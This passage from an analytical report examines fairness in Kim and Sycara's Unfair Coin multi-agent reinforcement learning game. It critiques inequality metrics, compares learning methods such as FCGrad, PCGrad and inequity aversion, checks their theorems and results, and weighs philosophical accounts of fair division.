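Unequal odds break the link. In the Unfair Coin game, the gap is:

*g* − *r* = 0.875 − (15*a* − *b*)/4

The 0.875 gap comes from the supply of coins and exists before either player takes one. Own-colour play involves no exploitation, yet its Gini is 0.4375, close to the maximum for two players. The gap closes only if red takes far more of green's coins than green takes of red's. In the equal split on the efficient line, red takes 35 of green's coins and green takes none of red's. If every such coin counted as exploitation, the most equal outcome would be more exploitative than the most unequal one in the table.

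This is why inequality is worth measuring separately in the Unfair Coin game, whereas in a symmetric game it mostly repeats what the players' actions already show. But neither a high nor a low Gini shows how the players treated each other. Judging that requires both the scores and a count of who took which coins.

### Who is behind, and by how much?

Nguyen and colleagues also object that measures such as the Gini coefficient and Jain's index combine who is treated unequally and how much into a single number. They constructed four allocations with nearly the same overall spread. In some, many agents differed slightly from the average, while in others a few differed greatly. The standard measures hardly distinguished the two patterns, although the second would call for larger transfers to particular agents.

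The Gini, geometric mean and minimum don't show which of the two players is behind, because they stay the same when the players swap scores. Own-colour play has a Gini of 0.4375 with green ahead. If red takes about 49 green coins and green takes no red ones, the scores are about 4 for green and 59 for red, which gives the same Gini with red ahead. Kim and Sycara avoid this problem by plotting each player's return separately alongside the summary measures.

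The replacement that Nguyen and colleagues propose would not help here. They allow each agent's result to differ from the mean by a set tolerance and count only the excess beyond it, in either direction. Their measure is the smallest amount of excess that would have to be moved between agents to give each an equal share. Two players are always equally far from their mean, so their excesses are equal and the measure is always zero, even if one player scores 150 points and the other 10. They also suggest a variant that treats results above and below the mean separately, which would at least show which player is ahead.

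Averaging across pairs can also hide the losing player. Suppose a researcher trains two pairs of agents. One pair settles into own-colour play and scores 150 and 10, while the other settles into indiscriminate play and scores −70 and 70. The average is 40 points for each colour, with a Gini of 0, although neither pair came close to an equal split. Taking the lowest return in each pair before averaging gives −30.

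## How do the learning methods tested in the game weigh one's own reward against the other's?

Kim and Sycara trained pairs of agents with seven methods. Of the two simplest, one maximizes only the agent's own return and the other only the collective return. A third, inequity aversion, subtracts penalties for unequal scores from the agent's own reward. The other four each combine the individual and collective goals by a different rule. All seven use the same basic policy-gradient learning procedure.

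### Policy gradients

A policy network has thousands of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The policy gradient has one entry per parameter and gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the expected return fastest. An agent can only estimate this direction from play. For each action in a batch of games, the training procedure computes the parameter change that would make the action more likely and multiplies it by the action's advantage, which is how much better things went than the agent had forecast. It then averages the results and moves the parameters a small step in that direction. Each agent changes only its own policy and treats its partner's behaviour as part of the environment.

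An agent with two goals has a gradient for each. The inner product of the two gradients is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If it is positive, a small step along one gradient also advances the other goal, but if it is negative, the step sets the other goal back and the gradients are in conflict.

### Own return, collective return and a fixed mix

Under individual reward, an agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, so training favours taking every coin. Under collective reward, it gets +1/2 for a coin of its own colour and −1/2 for a coin of its partner's colour, so training favours taking only its own colour. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017) describes both behaviours in the original Coin Game, as Lerer and Peysakhovich had earlier.

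Collective reward credits an agent for coins it did nothing to collect. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, warn that this can produce "lazy" agents. The risk is especially high for the red player, because in own-colour play fifteen of every sixteen points in its training signal come from coins that green collected.

The method that Kim and Sycara call Weighted follows both goals in fixed proportions:

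Update = (1 − β) × individual gradient + β × collective gradient

The experiments in the Unfair Coin game use β = 0.5. The agent's own return counts both separately and as half of the collective return, so its total weight is 1 − β/2, and the partner's is β/2. At β = 0.5, these weights are 3/4 and 1/4. Taking the partner's coin is then worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = +1/4, so the agent still gains by taking it. In general, taking it is worth 1 − 3β/2, which reaches zero only at β = 2/3 (own calculation).

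That calculation assumes that a coin the agent leaves is never collected. If the partner would collect it, then at β = 0.5 leaving it is worth 1/4 of the partner's point to the agent, exactly as much as taking it. Theft therefore stops being worthwhile at a β between 1/2 and 2/3, depending on how likely the partner is to pick up the coin. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that trained agents leave few coins uncollected, so under the mix used in the Unfair Coin game, taking a coin and leaving it would be worth nearly the same to the agent.

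The same threshold appears in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines a game's self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep, passing the rest to the others, while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the others do. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 and a cooperator gives its partner 3, so the level is 3/4. The same amounts are at stake in a contested coin. The fifteen-to-one odds don't change the threshold, because each theft has the same effect whatever the coin's colour.

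In Willis and colleagues' method, the players transfer reward to each other. If green and red each gave the other a quarter of its points after own-colour play in a run of 160 coins, green would finish on 115 and red on 45 (own calculation). Kim and Sycara's weights only affect training, and the players transfer no points.

Near a threshold, small changes in the weights can change the outcome a lot. Willis and colleagues (2025) started with selfish agents and gradually reduced the share of its own reward that each agent kept. In one seven-player game, the group's total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33 per cent and 540 when they kept 29 per cent. Kim and Sycara report results for other values of β only for Harvest, a game in which agents can pick apples faster than the apples regrow.

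A fixed mix also cannot aim for an equal split. Along the efficient line from own-colour play, red gains 1 point for every 3 that green loses. Red therefore does best with own-colour play if it gives its own return less than three times the weight of green's, and by taking every green coin if it gives it more. At exactly three to one, all points on the line are equally good, so red has no reason to stop when the scores are level (own calculation). *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) notes that mixtures of selfish and social reward also miss efficient outcomes wherever the frontier curves inwards.

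The agents in *D3C* learn during training how much weight to give their own reward and the other's. In the ordinary Coin Game, they learned to cooperate, then defected for a while as both agents' weights swung towards self-interest, and then cooperated again.

### Inequity aversion

Inequity aversion makes the agent's reward depend on the gap between the players. The formula comes from two economists, Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, who wanted to explain why people act fairly in some experiments and selfishly in others. For two players it is:

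Utility = own payoff − A × max(other − own, 0) − B × max(own − other, 0)

*A* is the penalty for each point by which a player is behind, and *B* is the penalty for each point by which it is ahead. (Fehr and Schmidt call them alpha and beta, but those letters have other meanings here.) Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so *A* is at least as large as *B*. They also assume that *B* lies between 0 and 1. At *B* = 0.5, a player who is ahead doesn't care whether it keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player. At *B* = 1, it would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce its lead, which they consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on *A*. A player with *A* = 4 who is behind is willing to pay a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25.

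The formula can give green a reason to yield when it is applied to the players' final scores. If red takes a coin that green would have collected, green loses 3 points, red gains 1 and the gap shrinks by 4. Green's utility changes by −3 + 4*B*, so green is better off yielding if *B* is above 3/4. If green left the coin on the ground, it would lose 1 point and the gap would shrink by 1, which lowers green's utility whenever *B* is below 1.

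For red, the same theft is worth 1 + 4*A* while it is behind and 1 − 4*B* once it is ahead. Red therefore stops at equality if *B* is above 1/4, well below green's threshold of 3/4 (own calculation). When *B* is between these values, red's thefts alone can equalize the scores, even though each one lowers green's reward under the formula.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted the formula to learning agents. Two players rarely earn their rewards at the same moment, so the adapted version compares running totals in which older rewards count for less. It worked best with *A* = 5 and *B* = 0.05. At those values, a theft would be worth 21 points to red while it was behind and 0.8 while it was ahead, so red would have no reason to stop stealing once the players were equal. Kim and Sycara do not report their values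 of *A* and *B*.

Unlike the Unfair Coin game, the games that Hughes and colleagues used also let a player give up 1 point to fine another player 50 points. In Harvest, agents that were averse to being behind fined those who picked too much. In the Unfair Coin game, a player can hurt its partner only by taking the partner's coins, and it earns a point for each one. Red's aversion to being behind and its pursuit of points therefore both push it to take its partner's coins. Hughes and colleagues caution that the mix of inequity-averse and other agents must be set carefully in games with asymmetric outcomes.

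### PCGrad and AgA

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, designed PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", for a single network that learns several tasks at once. Kim and Sycara use it with the individual and the collective return as the two tasks. When the gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each one the part that works against the other:

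Adjusted *g*₁ = *g*₁ − (*g*₁·*g*₂ / |*g*₂|²) *g*₂

The dot is the inner product, and |*g*₂| is the length of *g*₂. The adjusted gradient is at right angles to *g*₂, so a very small step along it leaves the second goal unchanged. PCGrad adjusts *g*₂ in the same way, and Kim and Sycara's version averages the two results.

Yu and colleagues proved that, for two tasks with bowl-shaped error surfaces, training with PCGrad ends either at the best combined result or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed and its adjustment reduces both to zero. They expect random variation between batches to keep training from stopping at the second kind of point. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to analyse in general.

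Altruistic gradient adjustment, or AgA, comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*. It starts from the collective gradient and adds a correction:

Update = *g*_col + λ(*g*_ind + *H g*_col)

*H* is a table of second derivatives that describes how the collective gradient changes with the parameters. The number λ sets the size of the correction, and a rule determines λ's sign at each update. Li and colleagues proved that, with the right sign, the correction turns the update towards nearby stable resting points of the collective goal and away from unstable ones. When λ is negative, the formula subtracts the agent's own gradient, so the correction can push an agent against its own interest.

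Li and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on the collective goal. In their two-player public goods game, the outcome with the highest total reward is also equal, so AgA could score well on equality without giving up any of that total. In the Unfair Coin game, own-colour play gives the highest total, and nothing in AgA would favour a more equal outcome over it.

Kim and Sycara don't report the size of λ in their test of AgA. Li and colleagues used 100 in their larger games. Kim and Sycara also write the formula in terms of returns, which agents maximize, whereas Li and colleagues wrote it in terms of losses, which agents minimize. Switching from losses to returns should reverse the sign of the *H* term, but the printed formula keeps the original sign. The two versions match only if Kim and Sycara's program also uses losses.

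### FCGrad

FCGrad, Kim and Sycara's own method, uses the same projection as PCGrad but applies it to only one of the two gradients. Each agent keeps two forecasts, one of its individual return and one of the collective return, and at every update it goes through these steps:

1. Compute the individual and the collective gradient and take their inner product.
2. If the inner product is zero or positive, follow the fixed mix with weight β.
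3. If it is negative, compare the expected individual return with the expected collective return.
4. If the individual return is lower, or the two are equal, project the individual gradient so that it no longer works against the collective one. Otherwise project the collective gradient so that it no longer works against the individual one.
5. Follow the projected gradient alone.

With two players, an agent's individual return is below the collective return exactly when it is below its partner's return. FCGrad therefore prioritizes the agent's own return when the agent is behind its partner and the collective return when it is ahead.

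A much simplified example shows how the rules differ (own calculation). Suppose a red player can adjust only its tendency to go for red coins and its tendency to go for green ones, and that any coin it leaves stays on the ground. Of every 16 coins, 1 is red and 15 are green. The player's individual gradient is then (1, 15) and its collective gradient is (0.5, −7.5). Their inner product is 0.5 − 112.5 = −112, so the two gradients conflict strongly.

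| Method | Push towards red coins | Push towards green coins |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 1 | 15 |
| Collective reward | 0.5 | −7.5 |
| Fixed mix, β = 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| PCGrad | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| FCGrad, red behind | 1.99 | 0.13 |
| FCGrad, red ahead | 1.00 | −0.07 |

Projection removes almost all of the push to take green coins and almost all of the push to leave them alone. The remaining update mostly pushes red to collect more red coins, which serves both goals. FCGrad's comparison of the two returns only determines whether the update also pushes red slightly towards green coins or slightly away from them. Once red collects every red coin it can, its two gradients are exactly opposed, and projection leaves no update.

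A green player with the same two choices has the gradients (15, 1) and (7.5, −0.5), listing green coins first. Their inner product is +112 because green coins are so common that the gradients' agreement over them outweighs the conflict over red ones. FCGrad therefore follows the fixed mix and pushes the green player to collect more green coins.

### What the theorems guarantee

Kim and Sycara prove two theorems about FCGrad. According to the first, an update lowers neither the agent's individual return nor the collective return if the step is small enough and both expected returns are smooth, meaning that their gradients don't change too abruptly. PCGrad has the same property for very small steps (own calculation), so FCGrad differs from it in which goal it favours when the individual and collective goals conflict.

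The proof considers one agent's update at a time, so it doesn't support Kim and Sycara's inference that all agents' individual returns improve if they all use FCGrad. For example, the theorem permits an update by red that adds 1 point to red's return and subtracts 1 from green's, because the average doesn't change. On a curved surface, a step at right angles to a goal's gradient can also lower that goal slightly, by an amount that shrinks with the square of the step size, but the proof treats every such step as safe.

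The second theorem says that the gap between an agent's individual return and the collective return shrinks to zero. With two players, that means equal scores. It needs three assumptions in addition to smoothness:

- The size of each step must not exceed the current gap divided by a constant that measures smoothness.
- The step sizes must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. This is a standard condition for learning from noisy estimates.
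- Conflict must recur. As long as the gap is larger than any chosen amount, the two gradients must come into conflict again at some later update.

Kim and Sycara consider it reasonable to assume that conflicts recur in games where self-interest and cooperation favor different actions. But they concede in their conclusion that this assumption "may not hold" in practice, because the choice of β affects how often conflicts arise.

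The proof relies on two conditions beyond these assumptions. The first is that a projected gradient keeps at least half the length of the shorter original gradient. This is guaranteed only if the angle between the two gradients is at most 150 degrees, and for the simplified red player it is about 172 degrees. The second is that the steps taken during conflicts add up to infinity by themselves, whereas the theorem assumes this only for all steps together. If conflicts recur but become rare, their steps may add up to too little to close the gap.

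### Does green yield or does red take?

Kim and Sycara expect fairness to come from green yielding coins, but FCGrad gives green no reason to do so. When green collects a green coin, its own return rises by 1 and the collective return by 1/2. If red would otherwise have taken the coin, the gains are 3 and 1. Both goals favour collecting the coin, so FCGrad has no conflict to resolve, and any mix of the two pushes green to collect it. Green may learn to ignore coins it can't reach in time, but that only saves it steps.

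The goals conflict when a player takes the other's coins, and fifteen in every sixteen coins are green's. If the scores become more equal than in own-colour play and no coins are left on the ground, red must be taking some of green's coins. Red could get them by reaching them first, while green still tries to collect every one.

The first theorem rules out the sacrifice that Kim and Sycara describe. Over 160 coins, the collective return is 80 in own-colour play, the highest possible, and 45 at the equal split. If no update by either player lowers the collective return, no series of updates leads from 80 to 45. Green's individual return would also have to fall, from 150 to 45, and green's own updates can't lower that either. Under the second theorem the gap will close, but closing it from own-colour play would violate the first theorem. At least one condition of the second proof must therefore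 fail there.

Agents can still reach the equal split from a worse starting point. Indiscriminate play leaves green on −70 and red on 70, with a collective return of 0. To get from there to 45 points each, green would have to stop taking red coins and collect 115 of its own instead of 75, winning back 40 that red had been taking. Green's return and the collective return would both rise. Red would lose 25 points, which the theorem allows if the loss results from green's updates.

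The theorems don't explain why training would stop once the returns are equal. Each further green coin that green wins from red raises green's own return by 3 and the collective return by 1, so green's updates still push it to collect more. Kim and Sycara's FCGrad agents finished with nearly equal returns, but several things could have kept them there, including red's speed, noisy gradient estimates, the small losses left out of the first proof, or coins that neither player collected. Showing that green yielded would require evidence that it passed up green coins it could have reached first.

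## What did the learning agents do, and does it show fairness?

Kim and Sycara's FCGrad agents finished with almost exactly equal scores. Agents trained on a fixed mix of their own and the collective return also came close to equal scores, although that method has no fairness rule. An even result in the Unfair Coin game can therefore have more than one cause.

### The runs and their scores

Kim and Sycara gave each agent its own neural network. Three convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns on the grid, feed a layer of 64 units, and the network then outputs a probability for each move. They trained the agents with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. For each update, the agents played 256 copies of the game in parallel for 1,000 steps each. Kim and Sycara ran each method four times with different random seeds and published the average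 scores.

| Method | Gini | Jain | Split of points, richer to poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 0.509 | 0.498 | 101 to −1 |
| Collective reward | 0.474 | 0.526 | 97 to 3 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.749 | 74 to 26 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.942 | 62 to 38 |
| Fixed mix (β = 0.5) | 0.048 | 0.991 | 55 to 45 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.994 | 54 to 46 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.999 | 51 to 49 |

The last column, calculated for this report from the Gini coefficients, gives percentages of the pair's total. Under individual reward, one player's return was negative, so the other player's share was slightly more than 100%.

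The two simplest methods gave the most unequal results, in opposite directions. Collective reward put green far ahead, and individual reward put red far ahead. Grupen, Selman and Lee had already observed in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* that maximizing a team's reward can treat individual members unfairly. Under collective reward, green got 97 per cent of the points, more than the 94 per cent it would have had if each player had taken all the coins of its own colour and no others. Red may have failed to pick up some of its own coins, as a "lazy" agent would. The difference would be explained if red left about 60 per cent of its coins, or if green took about a fifth of them (own calculation).

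AgA's two scores are inconsistent. When a pair's total is positive, Jain's index is at least 1 minus the Gini coefficient, and the same holds for averages over several such runs. A Gini of 0.238 therefore requires a Jain's index of at least 0.762 (own calculation), but the published figure is 0.749. Perhaps some AgA games ended with a negative total, which makes the Gini negative and lowers its average, or perhaps Kim and Sycara averaged the two measures differently. Either way, the 74 to 26 split is only a rough guide.

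Kim and Sycara plot the mean, geometric mean and minimum return for each method instead of tabulating them. They describe a minimum far below the mean under collective reward, individual reward and AgA, and much closer to it under PCGrad and FCGrad. FCGrad's three figures were nearly the same, and its minimum was the highest of any method.

### Why selfish training favours red

Red came out ahead even though fifteen coins in sixteen are green. Kim and Sycara suggest that the two agents learned at different speeds. Green is often penalized because there are so many green coins for red to steal, while red "learns without such penalties" and improves faster. (Red is also penalized when green takes a red coin, but red coins are rare.) This explanation is plausible because a loss of 2 points caused by red's move carries little information about whether green's own last move was good, so it adds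 noise to green's training.

But the payoffs for indiscriminate play already put red ahead without any difference in learning speed, and red doesn't need half of the green coins to lead. Take four green coins, and suppose that green collects three and red one. Green gains 3 points and loses 2, which leaves it with 1, and red also has 1. If red takes more than one green coin in four, it earns more from green coins than green does. The same arithmetic applies to red coins with the roles reversed. So if each player takes the same share *a* of the other's coins, the gap between green and red is

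*g* − *r* = 0.875 × (1 − 4*a*) per coin

and red leads whenever *a* is above a quarter (own calculation). The selfish agents in SocialJax, at about 38 per cent, were well above that.

The Gini coefficient gives a rough idea of how many green coins red took. A value of 0.509 implies that green's return was just below zero. Green breaks even on its own colour when it keeps two coins for every one it loses, so red probably took about a third of the green coins (own calculation). If green had learned much more slowly than red, we would expect red to have taken a larger share than the 38 per cent seen in SocialJax. The result can therefore be explained without a difference in learning speed, but the estimate can't rule one out, because it comes from an average over four runs that may have differed.

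### Near-equality without a fairness rule

The fixed mix takes no account of who is ahead, yet it produced a split of about 55 to 45.

The one-in-four rule suggests how this could happen. With collective reward, the players steal almost nothing and green finishes far ahead. With individual reward, they steal about a third of each other's coins and red finishes ahead. The scores are equal at a rate between these two, when each player takes a quarter of the other's coins. If both players stole at the same rate, the fixed mix's Gini would correspond to a rate of 24 or 26 per cent, depending on which player was ahead (own calculation). A method that produces a rate near a quarter will look fair even though it isn't designed to equalise scores.

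This crossing point is at *a* = 1/4 whatever the odds, because the gap is (2*p* − 1)(1 − 4*a*) for any proportion of green coins *p*. Raising the owner's penalty for a stolen coin from 2 points to 4 would move it to a theft rate of one in six (own calculation).

Guo and colleagues ran an experiment in the ordinary Coins game that helps check where theft should stop. They used Willis and colleagues' reward transfers to vary how much a partner's point was worth to an agent, relative to a point of its own. I calculated the last column myself, assuming that the agents collected about 163 coins in every case.

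| Value of a partner's point | Total return | Share of the other's coins taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 39 | 38% |
| 1/4 | 93 | 21% |
| 1/2 | 162 | under 1% |
| 3/4 | 163 | under 1% |
| 1 (common reward) | 164 | under 1% |

The threshold calculated for the fixed mix, a β between 1/2 and 2/3, corresponds to a partner's point being worth between a third and a half of one's own. The results agree with this, since theft was still common when a partner's point was worth a quarter of one's own and had almost disappeared when it was worth half. But theft had already fallen considerably at a quarter, where stealing should still have been the better choice, so the agents' behaviour changed more gradually than the calculation implies.

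In Kim and Sycara's fixed mix, a partner's point is worth a third of one's own. This weight is in the range where theft falls fastest, so a small change in β could change the split considerably. But the SocialJax figures don't predict an even split at β = 0.5. Linear interpolation between the published values would give a theft rate of about 14 per cent at a weight of one third, with green getting roughly 76 per cent of the points (own calculation). The real agents split the points much more evenly, so unless they left coins uncollected, red must have taken more green coins than this comparison suggests.

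One possible reason is the entropy bonus, which rewards agents for varying their moves. Kim and Sycara gave it a weight of 0.1 in the Unfair Coin game, ten times the weight they used in Cleanup and Harvest. When an agent gains about as much by taking a coin as by leaving it, the bonus could determine how often it takes one. Collective training used the same bonus and produced little theft by red, but its reward clearly discouraged theft. This is a guess, and nobody has published the runs that would test it.

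### What would count as fair behaviour?

Researchers can build fairness into training, as Kim and Sycara did with FCGrad, whose updates depend on which player is behind. Nearly equal scores under FCGrad are therefore evidence that the method works, but not that learning agents develop a preference for sharing.

Other designs promote equality through the training goal or through contracts. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) builds alpha-fairness into the training goal, and a higher alpha mostly led to more equal results in Harvest and Cleanup. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) adds a principal, a third party that learns which contracts to offer the players. In its coin game, players earn 1 point for a coin of their own colour and 0.2 for any other, scaled by player type, with no penalty for theft. The contracts produced nearly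 equal outcomes and high total welfare, whereas contracts learned greedily made the system collapse.

An explicit concern for equality doesn't guarantee the most equal result. Inequity aversion gave a split of 62 to 38, less even than the fixed mix or PCGrad, though other values for its two penalties might have made the split more even.

To show emergent fairness, agents would have to arrive at an even division although nothing in their training compared the scores, and keep to it or return to it when circumstances changed. The fixed mix and PCGrad meet the first requirement, but nobody has tested the second. If a slightly different β or penalty put one player far ahead, the near-equality in the published runs would be a coincidence of the settings.

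The trained agents probably can't respond to unfairness during a game. In Kim and Sycara's set-up, the training procedure uses both players' rewards, but the policy acts on the agent's local view of the grid. SocialJax represents that view as a grid of objects, and the network that Kim and Sycara describe has no memory of earlier steps. An FCGrad agent that was 30 points behind would therefore choose the same moves as one that was 30 points ahead, if the grid around it looked the same. Between games, the training procedure compares the players' scores and adjusts the network. After training, the agents follow a fixed policy that gave equal returns in the conditions where they learned it.

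Guo and colleagues also tested social value orientation, a method that sets an explicit target for how reward should be divided. Each agent has a target angle, which represents a ratio of its partner's reward to its own, and it loses reward when the actual ratio departs from that target. A target of 45 degrees means equal rewards. In the ordinary Coins game, agents with this target earned a total of 160, almost as much as the 162 earned by agents with the fully altruistic target of 90 degrees. But both coin colours are equally likely in that game, so agents that collect only their own colour achieve both equal rewards and a high total. Testing the same method in the Unfair Coin game would show how many points the agents give up to reach equality.

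### Who took which coins?

Kim and Sycara say that green must yield coins to make the outcome fair. Their evidence is the agents' returns, but several patterns of play produce equal returns. The figures below are points from a run of 160 coins (own calculation).

| What the players do | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Red takes 35 of the 150 green coins, green takes no red ones | 45 | 45 |
| Each takes a quarter of the other's coins | 40 | 40 |
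| Each keeps to its own colour, and green leaves 140 of its coins on the ground | 10 | 10 |

All three have a Gini of 0 and a Jain's index of 1. FCGrad's high minimum return is evidence against the third, at least in its extreme form, but it barely helps distinguish the first two, which differ by only 5 points per player.

Guo and colleagues warn that an agent's return doesn't fully capture its behaviour, so they count own-colour coins. In their August 2025 preprint, Kim and Sycara don't report this count, who took which coins, or how many coins stayed on the ground. Their evidence supports the claim that the scores were nearly equal, but it is not enough to show that green learned to yield.

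### How much can four runs show?

Some of the differences are too large to doubt. Collective reward gave one player about 97 per cent of the points, an imbalance whose direction follows from the rules of the game, while FCGrad gave each player about half. The order of the best three methods is less certain because the table of Gini and Jain scores has no error bars, although Kim and Sycara report the variance of the individual returns elsewhere.

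The averages limit how uneven any single run could have been. If FCGrad's average Jain's index of 0.999 comes from four runs with positive totals, none of them can have been more unequal than about 54 to 46. For the fixed mix, which averaged 0.991, the limit is about 60 to 40 (own calculation). So neither method reached its average by combining one pair in which green won easily with another in which red did.

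Four runs per method are few for a ranking. If FCGrad and another method were equivalent, there would still be a 2 in 70 chance, or about 3 per cent, that all four runs of either method were more equal than all four runs of the other. FCGrad is compared with six other methods, and the usual correction for six comparisons raises the figure to 17 per cent (own calculation). The data could therefore at best hint that FCGrad gives more equal results than PCGrad.

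More seeds would solve only part of the problem, because they repeat the same conditions. Kim and Sycara tested one pair of colour probabilities, one map, one penalty and one value of β. These runs don't show whether FCGrad would keep the scores level if theft were more harmful, or whether the fixed mix did well only because β was 0.5.

### Runs that would separate the explanations

The easiest improvement is to record every coin, with its colour, who took it and how far away each player was. This would show whether green passed up green coins within its reach or red reached them first. Counting the uncollected coins would show how much of the equality comes from waste.

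The same record would help explain red's lead under selfish training. If green learns more slowly, it should collect fewer coins than red, and the gap should narrow with longer training. If the payoffs cause the lead, both players should collect about the same number of coins, and red should stay ahead. Researchers could also hide the 2-point losses from green during training but count them in the final scores. If red still wins by as much, the losses did not hold back green's learning.

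Training the fixed mix at β = 0.3 and β = 0.7 would test whether it is even-handed by accident. The lower value should encourage theft and help red, while the higher should discourage theft and help green. FCGrad should keep the scores closer together, since it follows the fixed mix only when its goals don't conflict.

Raising the penalty from 2 points to 4 would test this better. Theft should then stop being worthwhile at a β between 1/3 and 2/5 (own calculation). At β = 0.5, the fixed mix should lead to own-colour play, with green getting about 94 per cent of the points. If FCGrad still produced equal scores, its comparison of returns would be equalising scores where the fixed mix can't.

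Another test, which needs no new training, would be to take a finished FCGrad pair and reverse the odds, so that red coins became the common ones. The scores would stay level if each player had learned to take a quarter of the other's coins. But if red had learned to take 23 per cent of the green coins while green took no red ones, red would get about 98 per cent of the points (own calculation).

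None of this would take much computing time. Kim and Sycara report training times of 2 to 8 hours per run on a server with five graphics cards. Twenty seeds for each of the seven methods would make 140 runs, which would take a little over nine days at 8 hours each, with one run per card (own calculation).

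## Is an equal split the fair outcome when the odds are unequal?

Kim and Sycara treat equal returns as the fair outcome, and their FCGrad agents came very close to that target. But with equal returns, the two players get at most 90 points between them from 160 coins, compared with 160 points when each keeps to its own colour. At least three other answers are defensible: each player should keep its own colour, each should do equally well relative to what was possible for it, or the two should share whatever they gain by not stealing from each other.

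Unless a source is named, the point totals below are this report's own calculations for a run of 160 coins. They assume, as before, that the players collect every coin and that each player is equally likely to win a race for a coin.

### Nobody earned the odds

Neither player did anything to get its colour. In own-colour play, green earns fifteen times as much as red without being any faster or more careful. Luck egalitarians, as the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2025) defines them, condemn any disadvantage that a person neither chose nor is to blame for.

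The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* credits the philosopher John Rawls with making luck central to debates about justice. Rawls compared people's starting points in life to the results of a lottery, which nobody deserves to win. Ronald Dworkin later separated two kinds of luck. Option luck is the result of a gamble a person could have declined, such as buying a lottery ticket. Brute luck is the result of any other risk, such as going blind from a genetic condition. Most egalitarians want to remove the effects of brute luck, and a player's colour is brute luck because the player could not refuse it.

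Rawls's difference principle also supports the equal split, though it doesn't value equality for its own sake. In the simple form of the principle that the encyclopedia uses, an outcome is unjust if the worst-off could have been better off. No pattern of play gives the poorer player more than 45 points, and only the equal split gives it that many. If green leaves most of its coins on the ground and both players finish on 10, the outcome is equal but unjust under this principle, because both could have had 45.

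The argument from luck, however, applies only to the part of the gap that luck produced. If red also scored badly because it walked past its own coins, as it may have done under collective reward, a rule of equal returns would make up for that too. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected, more basically, that equality doesn't remove luck's influence on what people get. The encyclopedia illustrates this with two people stranded on separate islands, one fertile and one barren. Luck produced the inequality between them, but an equal distribution wouldn't necessarily be any less a matter of luck. If Hurley is right, equality has to be justified by something other than the aim of removing luck.

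Another way to deal with luck is to equalize the players' prospects instead of their scores. The encyclopedia attributes a view of this kind to Peter Vallentyne, who thinks justice requires people to have equally good prospects at the start. Suppose a coin toss decided who played green. Under own-colour play, each player's expected score would then be (150 + 10)/2 = 80 points, compared with 45 from an equal split. A player that didn't know its colour and aimed only to maximize its average score would choose the coin toss over the equal split.

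The usual reply is that a fair lottery can still lead to an unjust society. If a society assigned babies to castes by lot, everyone would start with the same prospects, but the caste system would still be unjust. In a repeated game, the players can avoid this problem by swapping colours after each episode, so that both average 80 points in fact as well as in expectation. Kim and Sycara's agents keep their colours, so the gap between them persists.

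### Each player keeps its own colour

Own-colour play gives the highest total, and neither player harms the other. Some philosophers care more about the absence of harm than about the final scores. Robert Nozick judged a distribution by how it came about, not by its pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that luck may determine what people are entitled to but denied that this weakens their entitlement. On this view, green can keep its 150 points because it took nothing from red.

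The equal split looks less fair when we consider that red has to take 35 green coins to reach it, so green loses 105 points. The encyclopedia describes a similar case in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one player cooperates because it doesn't want to exploit the other, and the other defects. It seems plausible that the resulting inequality is unjust, even though the cooperator knowingly took a risk. A red player that takes green coins while green leaves the red ones alone is acting much like the defector, unless green gives the coins up willingly.

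The weak point in this argument is the assumption that green owns the green coins. The rules don't assign ownership. They reward either player for any coin and take 2 points from green when red collects a green one. Without that penalty, a green coin would be worth one point to whoever reached it, and it would be hard to see why one player should have fifteen-sixteenths of the coins. So the case for own-colour play depends on the harm a theft causes. That harm is a good reason for red not to take green coins without green's consent, but it doesn't show that green is entitled to refuse every request to share.

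### Equal standing within each player's own range

Demir and colleagues argue that equal returns are the wrong target when players differ, because pursuing them can punish cooperation. Suppose two agents collect only their own coins, but one earns more per coin. A method that compares raw scores treats the gap as unfair and lowers both agents' training rewards, although neither has harmed the other. The lower-earning agent can then improve its reward by defecting, since that narrows the gap. In Harvest, another of their games, the agents with lower rewards attacked the others for this reason.

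They tested two methods of this kind. One was inequity aversion. The other was social value orientation with a target of 45 degrees, which stands for equal rewards. The method works out each agent's angle from recent rewards:

Angle = arctan(partner's recent reward / own recent reward)

An agent that gets everything has an angle of 0 degrees, and one whose partner gets everything has an angle of 90. The penalty is proportional to the distance between an agent's angle and the target. For the final scores from own-colour play in the Unfair Coin game, the formula gives green an angle of about 4 degrees and red about 86. Both are about 41 degrees from the equal-rewards target of 45, so both agents lose reward even though they cooperated.

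Demir and colleagues point out that the formula also has a problem with negative scores. After indiscriminate play, green has −70 points and red has 70, but the formula gives −45 degrees for both, so it doesn't show which player came out ahead.

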